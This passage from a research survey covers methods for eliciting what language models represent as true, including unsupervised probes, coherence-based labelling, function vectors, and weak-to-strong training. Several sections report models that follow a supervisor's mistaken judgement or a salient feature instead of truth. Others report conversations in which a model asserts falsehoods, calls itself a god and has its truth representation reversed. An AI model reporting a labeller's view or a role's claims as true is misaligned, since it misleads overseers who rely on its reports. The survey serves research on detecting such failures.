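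Alice's opinion was random, so it contradicted the review about half the time. Correct labels on those reviews would have separated the two concepts, so aliasing can't explain this failure. A method without labels uses the same reviews, but nothing in the data indicates which concept it should follow.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only detect whether the last word of the text matches the word in Alice's sentence, rather than represent her opinion. They also tried a version in which Alice doesn't state her opinion. Instead, the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering mostly identified the correct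 topic. Word matching is a less likely explanation here, but the texts end with what "Alice says", so her wrong answer is also the one that fits the context.

Even a meaningless feature can be salient enough for a method without labels to find. When Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts by their final word. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so the word's own effect cancels when the probe compares them. These probes must therefore have used an interaction between the word and the label before it.

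The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. The probes reliably tracked Alice's opinion only when she repeated it several times. This suggests that post-training can change which feature is most salient.

### Why the strongest feature wins

CCS finds salient features mainly because of the confidence term in its loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with one of the two loss terms removed. On five datasets, the full method scored 87 to 100%, probes with only the confidence term scored 81 to 100%, and probes with only the consistency term scored 60 to 70%. The consistency-only probes still scored only 58 to 74% after changes that ruled out the trivial solution of always answering 0.5.

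A probability near 0 or 1 requires a large score *w · h*. If the length of *w* is fixed, it must point in a direction along which the activations vary a lot to produce large scores. Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on film reviews, where probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained with only the consistency term had almost no component along the main directions of variance, since a direction along which the activations hardly change can satisfy that term.

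PCA makes the role of salience easier to see. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair and got an average accuracy of 70.1%, almost the same as CCS. Suppose, in a simplified example, that this difference has two components, *a · t* for the review and *b · s* for Alice's opinion, where *t* and *s* are 1 for positive and −1 for negative. Because Alice's opinion is random, the components are uncorrelated, with variances *a²* and *b²*. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the direction of greatest variance is (0, 1), which ignores the review. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, it is (1, 0), which ignores Alice's opinion. PCA's top direction therefore gives all the weight to the stronger feature, whereas the mean difference in the earlier two-feature example blended truth with the supervisor's verdict.

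Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their method has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on random starting values, and it is about as accurate as CCS. It should reduce the bias towards high-variance directions. But it can't by itself distinguish truth from Alice's opinion, because both take opposite values within a pair.

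### Labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues applied a similar idea to prompting. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for labels that a model finds coherent as a set. As Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, it scores a labelled dataset *D* by

*U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples and their labels) − I(D)*

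The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each example *xᵢ*, the prompt contains the other examples with their labels, and *P* is the probability the model gives to the label *yᵢ*. *I(D)* counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths question that are both labelled "true". *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Without *I(D)*, giving every example the same label can score well, because such labels are easy to predict. On one dataset, this happened almost every time Wen and colleagues left out *I(D)*.

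There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises and may keep it even if *U* falls, though this becomes less likely as the search continues. Wen and colleagues then use the finished labels in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

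The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models did about as well as models trained on correct labels. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant replies, they did better than models trained on labels from crowd workers.

| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
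| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

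Truth can score well on both parts of *U*, but so can any other concept that the model can infer from examples. If the labels recorded Alice's answers, the model could predict each one from the rest, and two contradictory answers still couldn't both be hers. Wen and colleagues also showed that ICM can fail to find a concept that isn't salient. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

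The result on TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around misconceptions, may not show that ICM labels answers by truth rather than common belief. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency check on this dataset may leak information about the correct labels. The check requires two answers to have the same label exactly when their correct labels match. If a question has several wrong answers and one is obviously wrong, the check forces the others to be labeled "false" too.

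Simpler methods also performed nearly as well as ICM. On GSM8K and Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own initial answers after removing contradictions, and nearly matched models trained on small sets of correct labels. They had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. These results cast doubt on whether mutual predictability is the main reason for ICM's high scores.

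Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability that performed about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods rewarding a wide margin between the two classes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a related account of the prompting methods, arguing that ICM and simpler forms of repeated self-labelling optimise the same quantity, exactly or approximately. The best labels by this measure are those with the shortest description according to the pretrained model. The result therefore depends on which concepts the model describes most easily, much as PCA depends on which features vary most.

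### Prompts and probes on the same data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) compared prompting and probing on data with salient features other than truth. The prompting methods included plain questions, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the labelled examples in the next round's prompt. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. The probing methods included CCS, PCA and a probe trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers. All these experiments used Llama 3.1 8B without post-training.

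The first test used maths questions from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge which was more correct. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three distractions to a randomly chosen solution:

- A professor agrees with its answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- It has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
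- It is in the past or future tense instead of the present. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement does the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. They don't measure salience separately, so this explanation partly restates the result. On a more charitable reading of the errors, a model that is unsure of the answer might reasonably give some weight to a professor's opinion, which is normally good evidence about a maths problem. A method could then still be tracking the model's best estimate, which the misleading prompt has changed.

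The second test used political statements from LIAR, a dataset in which political leaning and factual accuracy are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly tracked political leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of many PCA directions still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy.

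The result was similar for online comments. When the task was to label whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception this time, and the PCA ensembles failed. No method avoided the salient feature in both tests.

In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but every method without labels for this task was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, or more confident. CCS and bootstrapped prompting found different features, neither of which was truth. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same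 researchers, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues did not test any fine-tuning methods, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning has the same weakness.

### How much agreement between methods proves

A prompt and a probe can give the same answers without either having found the intended concept. Their agreement would be reasonable evidence that both had found it if their mistakes were independent. In that case, two methods that are each right 60% of the time would agree on 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52% of balanced yes-or-no questions. Much higher agreement would need another explanation. Both methods may be tracking truth, or both may be tracking some other feature. For example, two methods that perfectly followed political leaning on LIAR would agree on every statement, even though each would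 be right about the facts only half the time.

Farquhar and colleagues found that, in every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have. They conclude that CCS's consistency term contributes little and that both methods mainly pick up the most prominent feature.

On LIAR, the tendency to pick up political leaning mattered more than the choice between prompting and probing. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that they track truth, unless they also agree on cases where truth and the most salient alternative concept give different answers. To check this, someone has to think of the alternative and know the truth in at least some of those cases. Methods without labels are meant for tasks where people can't supply that knowledge, so a failure could go unnoticed, as Canavan and colleagues warn.

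### Ensembles and easy labels

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising the activations more thoroughly. Ordinary normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the paper notes that the next most salient feature may not be knowledge either. Cluster-norm groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately, which should remove features that distinguish the groups. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths questions with a professor's opinion, it did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA.

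Another remedy is to combine many directions in the hope that at least one represents truth. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and weighted them in two ways. The first method used no labels and added the directions one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. The second gave more weight to directions that did better on the easy number comparisons. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task received about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

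The PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity in the online comments. Combining directions can dilute a feature that dominates only the first one, but this doesn't help if the feature also influences many of the others. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the directions so that those with high variance wouldn't dominate, but this made the ensembles worse on the maths questions with a professor's opinion.

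Training can also use the easy labels directly. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss for the hard task and an ordinary supervised loss for the number comparisons. This only sometimes improved on either approach alone. Adding more of Marks and Tegmark's simple statements to the easy data made little difference in early tests of a purely supervised probe. One likely reason is that number comparisons contain no professors or political opinions. Their labels can help rule out a direction unrelated to truth, but they can't train a probe to ignore a feature that never appears in the comparisons.

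## How instructions, examples and conversations change what is represented

Rewording a question adds no evidence about the answer, whereas adding a professor's opinion does. A method that reliably tracked one concept should therefore give the same answer to the original and reworded questions, but prompting often gives different answers. The new wording may have changed what the model represents, or only how the model turns the same representation into an answer.

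### Answers under equivalent wordings

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers of 13 models depend on a question's wording. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rephrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini and a separate classifier both judged it equivalent to the original. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain why a model's answers differ between wordings.

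Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But up to 23% of questions received a different verdict under the original wording than under the majority of wordings, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. For example, GPT-3.5's verdict changed on 16% of TruthfulQA questions, but changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so its accuracy was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% by majority vote over the wordings.

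Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, because the graders of factual answers could also mark a question as not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of questions. It was right on 9.1% in the original wording and on 6.8% by majority vote, so at most 15.9% of questions changed to or from a correct answer. The remaining changes, at least a quarter of the total, were between a wrong answer and no answer.

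Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, three rewordings of the instructions gave the same label as the original for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. Most disagreements were small, and on a finer scale of exposure, 96 to 98% of labels stayed within one step of the original.

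### How much comes from the scoring

Some reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. In multiple-choice tests, they often compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and ignore what it would write. A model that would write "The answer is B" may then get a poor score because it assigns little probability to a bare "B".

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in instruction wording and answer format. With probability scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates (standard deviation 0.28). When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the difference, since accuracy on maths problems was about equally stable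 under a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions.

The wording of the options matters too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrowed the gap between English and Spanish results in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of evaluation. This is convincing for average accuracy, but less so for individual questions. Even when people judged the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, the verdict varied across the 12 templates for 27% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, which has very difficult science questions, it varied for 48%.

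A changed answer doesn't prove that the model represents the question differently. If the threshold between two answers depends on the wording, as it did in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a small change in wording can reverse an answer that was close to the threshold. Researchers have to compare the activations to find out whether two prompts call up the same concept.

### Function vectors

Most of these comparisons concern tasks rather than truth. To get a model to name capital cities, a researcher can give it an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") or examples (Japan followed by Tokyo, Chile followed by Santiago). Either prompt must produce some internal state that makes the model answer "Cairo" when given "Egypt".

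Function vectors are one way to isolate that state. They are built from attention heads, components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head outputs a vector, which the model adds to the current token's activation. Todd and colleagues developed the method in 2024 for prompts with examples. It has five steps:

1. Collect prompts whose examples show the task and which the model completes correctly. For each head, average its output at the last token.
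2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might be paired with Santiago. The prompt no longer shows the task, and the correct answer usually becomes less probable.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The increase in the probability of the correct answer is the head's score. If "Cairo" goes from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15.
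4. Select the heads with the highest average scores across tasks, and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.
5. Add this vector to the activations in a prompt that doesn't show the task, and see whether the model performs it.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions and applied it to about 50 simple tasks. Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so in step 2 they replaced each instruction with an uninformative text of similar length and probability: random strings of tokens, passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, adding the resulting vector to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

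The 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven heads in common in the models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion. This overlap is small but larger than chance would produce, since each 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average.

Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one. For some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so at least part of the benefit came from steering more strongly. Any remaining benefit could come from the two vectors carrying different information about the task.

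Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) to select the heads and the other kind to average their outputs. Accuracy usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way round. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to help somewhat with learning from examples, while the heads most important for examples contribute less to following instructions.

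Instruction vectors also worked better in post-trained models. In three base models, adding the instruction vector from the post-trained version raised accuracy almost to that version's level. The base models could evidently do many of the tasks once they had the vector, so post-training may have mainly taught them to produce it from an instruction.

### Why separate heads need not mean separate concepts

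Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples do not produce a common task representation through function vectors, though they acknowledge that their method may have missed one.

The model could end up with the same representation of the task even if the procedure selects different heads for examples and instructions. Heads add their outputs to the same activation, so two different heads could write the same information there, and later layers would not need to distinguish them. The procedure also selects heads for different jobs, since a head scores well with examples if it makes up for shuffled answers, and with instructions if it makes up for a missing instruction.

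In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected heads differently and found much more overlap. They identified the words that each head's output would make more probable, and looked for heads whose words describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models Davidson and colleagues studied, instructions and examples shared on average 73% of these heads.

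The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues compared heads separately for each task and used only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their criterion was also lenient, since a head qualified if its top ten words included a task word in at least 10% of prompts. An intervention provides better evidence. When they copied the heads' average outputs into a prompt that contained only the query, outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects on accuracy. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have this effect.

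These shared heads may also explain some of the model's sensitivity to wording. In one antonym test, accuracy differed by a factor of four between prompts. The heads were more active in prompts that led to correct answers, and strengthening their output corrected some of the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that a weak task signal is overridden by other associations. For example, when asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the model may name the film it appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of the manufacturer, Dodge. On this account, the failed wording calls up the same task as the successful one, but too weakly to determine the answer.

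Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show that function vectors can differ even when the concept stays the same. Their prompts all included examples and presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language or multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions.

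Two vectors can share a part and still have a cosine near zero. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1, for the relation, and its own part of length 3, for the format. If the shared part and the two format parts are all perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the vectors is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, even if the format differed. They summed the outputs of these heads into what they call a concept vector. Few of these heads were also among those with the strongest effect on answers, and in Llama 3.1 70B the top 20 heads by each measure did not overlap at all.

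Both kinds of vector were tested on prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B would normally give the French translation. The table lists what each antonym vector made more probable.

| Format of the examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
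| Open questions in French | French antonyms | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector encodes both the relation and the prompt's format, while the concept vector mostly encodes the relation. Although concept vectors depend less on format, they generally had smaller effects on the model's answers than function vectors did, and almost no effect in prompts without examples.

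### What prompts do to the geometry of activations

Function vectors reduce a prompt's effect to one vector per task. Other studies examine how a prompt rearranges the activations of many texts. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had base models classify sentences into five emotion categories, such as joy and anger. They measured how easily linear boundaries could separate the categories' activations, whether or not the model used those boundaries.

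Examples made the categories easier to separate in the activations of the sentence itself, from the early and middle layers onward. This happened even when the examples had the wrong labels and, to a lesser extent, when they illustrated another task. Instructions had little effect on those activations and mainly changed the activations of the last token, where the model prepares its answer. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in place of words before the text, mostly affected the later layers.

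Good separation between categories did not guarantee accurate answers. With five examples in the prompt, Kirsanov and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples they chose, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. Yet the separation in the final layer hardly varied, and even in the worst runs it was better than with an instruction. They attribute the failures to a mismatch between the activations and the model's fixed way of converting them into words. Their measure of separation can't show that the categories stayed in the same directions, because rotating all the activations would leave it unchanged.

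Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave a model the same texts after two different instructions, such as a question about the topic and a question about the emotion. They then searched for a single map that would turn the activations under the first instruction into those under the second. They began with a shift, which adds the same vector to every activation, and then allowed rotation with uniform scaling, separate scaling of each axis, any affine map and finally a nonlinear map. An affine map has the form *Mh + b*, where *M* is a matrix that can mix the components of the activation *h*, and *b* is a shift.

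In three language models and three models that also process images, the shift explained the largest share of the change. But a shift doesn't change the distances between texts, so it can't group them by emotion instead of topic. The affine map was the first to nearly reproduce the new grouping. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the activation at one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. The shift alone moved the answers substantially towards the second instruction, and the more flexible maps moved them closer still. They studied only instructions, and changed only one layer and one token at a time.

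A shift changes every text's probe score by the same amount, *w · b*, so the threshold may need adjusting, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. An affine map can change the ranking, because the score becomes *w · (Mh + b) = (Mᵀw) · h + w · b*. Apart from the constant *w · b*, this is the score that a probe with direction *Mᵀw* would give the original activation *h*.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, traced the path of Gemma-2-27B's activations from one token to the next. The path became straighter in ordinary text and in word sequences generated by long walks through a hidden grid, where straighter paths went with better predictions. In prompts with examples, straightening was inconsistent and unrelated to success on the task. The researchers suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for different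 kinds of context.

Context also changes the directions that represent truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the angle between truth vectors for statements with and without added context. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in middle layers, but never coincided. When the context contradicted what the model had learned in training, the vectors diverged again in later layers.

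### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the representation of truth can reverse completely, not just become harder to read. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question, they ran the model once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and saved the activation at that word. They then used logistic regression to find a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones.

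Let *φ(q, a)* be the score along this direction for answer *a* to question *q*. Lampinen and colleagues add up the following margin over all questions, where *a⁺* is the factual answer and *a⁻* the other one:

*φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)*

Suppose the factual answer scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, so the margin is 5. If a conversation raises both scores by 4, the margin is still 7 − 2 = 5. An equal shift in both scores therefore can't make the margin negative, so a negative margin means the two answers have switched order along the direction.

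In the first experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted the direction without any earlier conversation. They then added a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives false answers to two questions. On new questions about basic facts, the margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the two false answers. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, and both results held in Qwen3 14B.

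The simplest explanation, which Lampinen and colleagues also offer, is aliasing. Without special instructions, the true answer is also the one that a post-trained assistant should give, so the labels fit both concepts. In opposite day, the two answers differ, and the direction followed the one that the context called for.

### Conversations that reverse a more robust direction

They then fitted a new direction on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the true answer as factual. The training data included disagreement cases, as did the data for the mixed-fitted probe in the game with allies and rivals, so the new direction could no longer succeed by following the answer that the context called for.

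Lampinen and colleagues tested it on two prewritten conversations, which they inserted as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative in both cases. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

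| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the reversal did not depend on the text coming from elsewhere. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version. The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, keeping only the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90% of general facts correctly without context. After a long conversation, the probes from these runs often did worse than chance even on general facts, so they were less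 robust than the supervised direction.

The margin could also switch back quickly after a reversal. In a scripted argument, two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and the margin went back and forth as the turn passed between them. At the end of the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model reviews and criticises its earlier answers. This undid much of the reversal but didn't bring the margin back above zero.

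Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions on that subject barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more. So reading about false claims isn't enough to cause the reversal, and it seems to matter that the model itself has taken the role of someone who asserts them.

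### Steering at different points of a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the effect of an intervention also depends on the conversation. They fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where it predicts whether the answer should be "Yes". Without context, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about both topics. The same intervention made the model more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation.

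A steering vector that works in short tests may therefore not have the same effect later in a conversation, and one that works in one long conversation may not work in another. The experiment also doesn't show that the factuality direction itself influences answers, because the steering direction came from a different token and predicted the model's next word, whereas the factuality direction compared answers already in the text.

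### Three readings of the reversal

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play rather than a change in the model's own estimate of what is true. The rapid switching in the scripted argument also counts against the idea that the conversation led the model to estimate that the claims about chakras were true, because its estimate would have had to change with every turn.

Research on role-play also suggests that the model's estimate of what is true doesn't change. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play a historical character, a truth probe scored falsehoods believed in the character's era slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same subjects, but it didn't score them as true. They also had the model assert these era-specific falsehoods and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Even after fine-tuning on the character's answers, the model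 defended only 14% of them, compared with 65% of statements that were true both then and now.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Sturgeon and colleagues read their probe at the end of a statement in the user's message. Lampinen and colleagues read theirs at the model's own "Yes" or "No", which may be more closely tied to what the model would say. Position alone probably doesn't explain the different results, since Sturgeon and colleagues' results were similar when the statement was in the model's own message. A long conversation in which the model has already made the claims may also have a stronger effect than a description of a character.

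A second reading is that the direction always represented what is right for the current role. This needs qualifying for the more robust direction, which was fitted to mark true answers even on opposite day, when the role called for false ones. That direction could still represent what the speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day knows that the Earth is smaller than the Sun and merely says the reverse, while the spiritual teacher in the chakras conversation presumably believes in chakras. "True" and "believed by the speaker" therefore agree on all the data used to fit the direction and differ only in the role-play. This reading also explains why the representation of general facts stays stable, because the teacher has no unusual beliefs about sound in space.

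The consciousness questions are harder to interpret because they are about "you". If "you" means a fictional conscious machine, "Yes" may be correct within the role, just as it is true in *The Lord of the Rings* that Frodo carried the One Ring. Questions about chakras that don't mention the speaker avoid this problem.

A third interpretation is that the direction represented truth at first but came to represent something else during the conversation. The steering result gives this some support. If the steered direction had meant "answer yes" throughout, adding it should not have pushed the model towards "No" after the chakras conversation. But the steered direction was not the factuality direction, which may not have changed in the same way.

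Two further experiments could help distinguish between these interpretations. The first would present the same claim about chakras, in the same conversation, as the answer of a second speaker who rejects such claims. The second would train a new probe on correctly labelled answers from many conversations whose characters disagree about the topic, then test it on a topic excluded from the training data.

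| Reading | Score of the false claim for a speaker who rejects it | New probe on an unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate changed | Still high | Follows the changed estimate |
| The direction represents the speaker's belief | Low | Finds the truth, if the model still represents it |
| The direction came to carry something else | Not predictable from the speaker's belief | Finds the truth, if the model still represents it |

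The scripted argument resembles the first experiment and favours the second reading, although it used the ambiguous questions about consciousness. The second experiment needs characters who disagree, because in a single conversation about chakras, a new probe could score well just by learning which claims the teacher makes and reversing them. It also needs the original probe alongside the new one. Jayabahu compared frozen and refitted probes and found that a new probe's score can change even when the original still distinguishes true claims from false ones.

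## Whether fine-tuning teaches the truth or the labeller's judgement

A probe leaves the model unchanged, so it can only pick out features that the activations already contain. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can also strengthen a feature, weaken it or create a new one. But training still rewards matching the labels, so systematic mistakes in them favour the supervisor simulator over the honest reporter. The proof by Friedl and colleagues covers only systems that fit such labels optimally. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, so only experiments can show how closely fine-tuned models copy their labeller.

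### A weaker model as the supervisor

Such an experiment needs labels with realistic mistakes, and also the correct answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got both by using a small language model in place of a human supervisor. (Burns had also led the work on contrast-consistent search.) They compared three models:

1. The supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
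2. The student is a larger model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The ceiling is the same larger model fine-tuned on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

*PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)*

where each term is a model's accuracy on the correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A perfect imitator of the supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

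Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks with yes/no answers | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size |
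| Which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, so they had not simply learned to imitate them. They did better still on the language benchmarks when Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term favours whatever the student already predicts confidently, so it helps only if those predictions are mostly right.

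When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's labels into a prompt as worked examples, the largest students did about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Linear probes trained on a weaker probe's labels broadly followed the same pattern as fine-tuning.

### Accuracy and copied mistakes

The PGR doesn't show how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and the ceiling model answers 900 correctly. Two students both get 800 right, so each has a PGR of 0.5.

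| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the supervisor is right (700 questions) | 680 | 560 |
| Right answers where the supervisor is wrong (300 questions) | 120 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 86% | 62% |
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated | 60% | 20% |

Student B is wrong on 20% of the questions that the supervisor gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, so its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. Student A is wrong on only 3% of the first group but 60% of the second. Some of these shared mistakes may be on questions that are hard for any model. But the ceiling model makes only 100 mistakes in total, so correct labels would have prevented at least 80 of the 180 mistakes that A shares with the supervisor.

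A student that was always right would agree with this supervisor on exactly 70% of the questions, so any higher agreement means the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so their students copied some mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

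Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence term reduced this copying further. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor.

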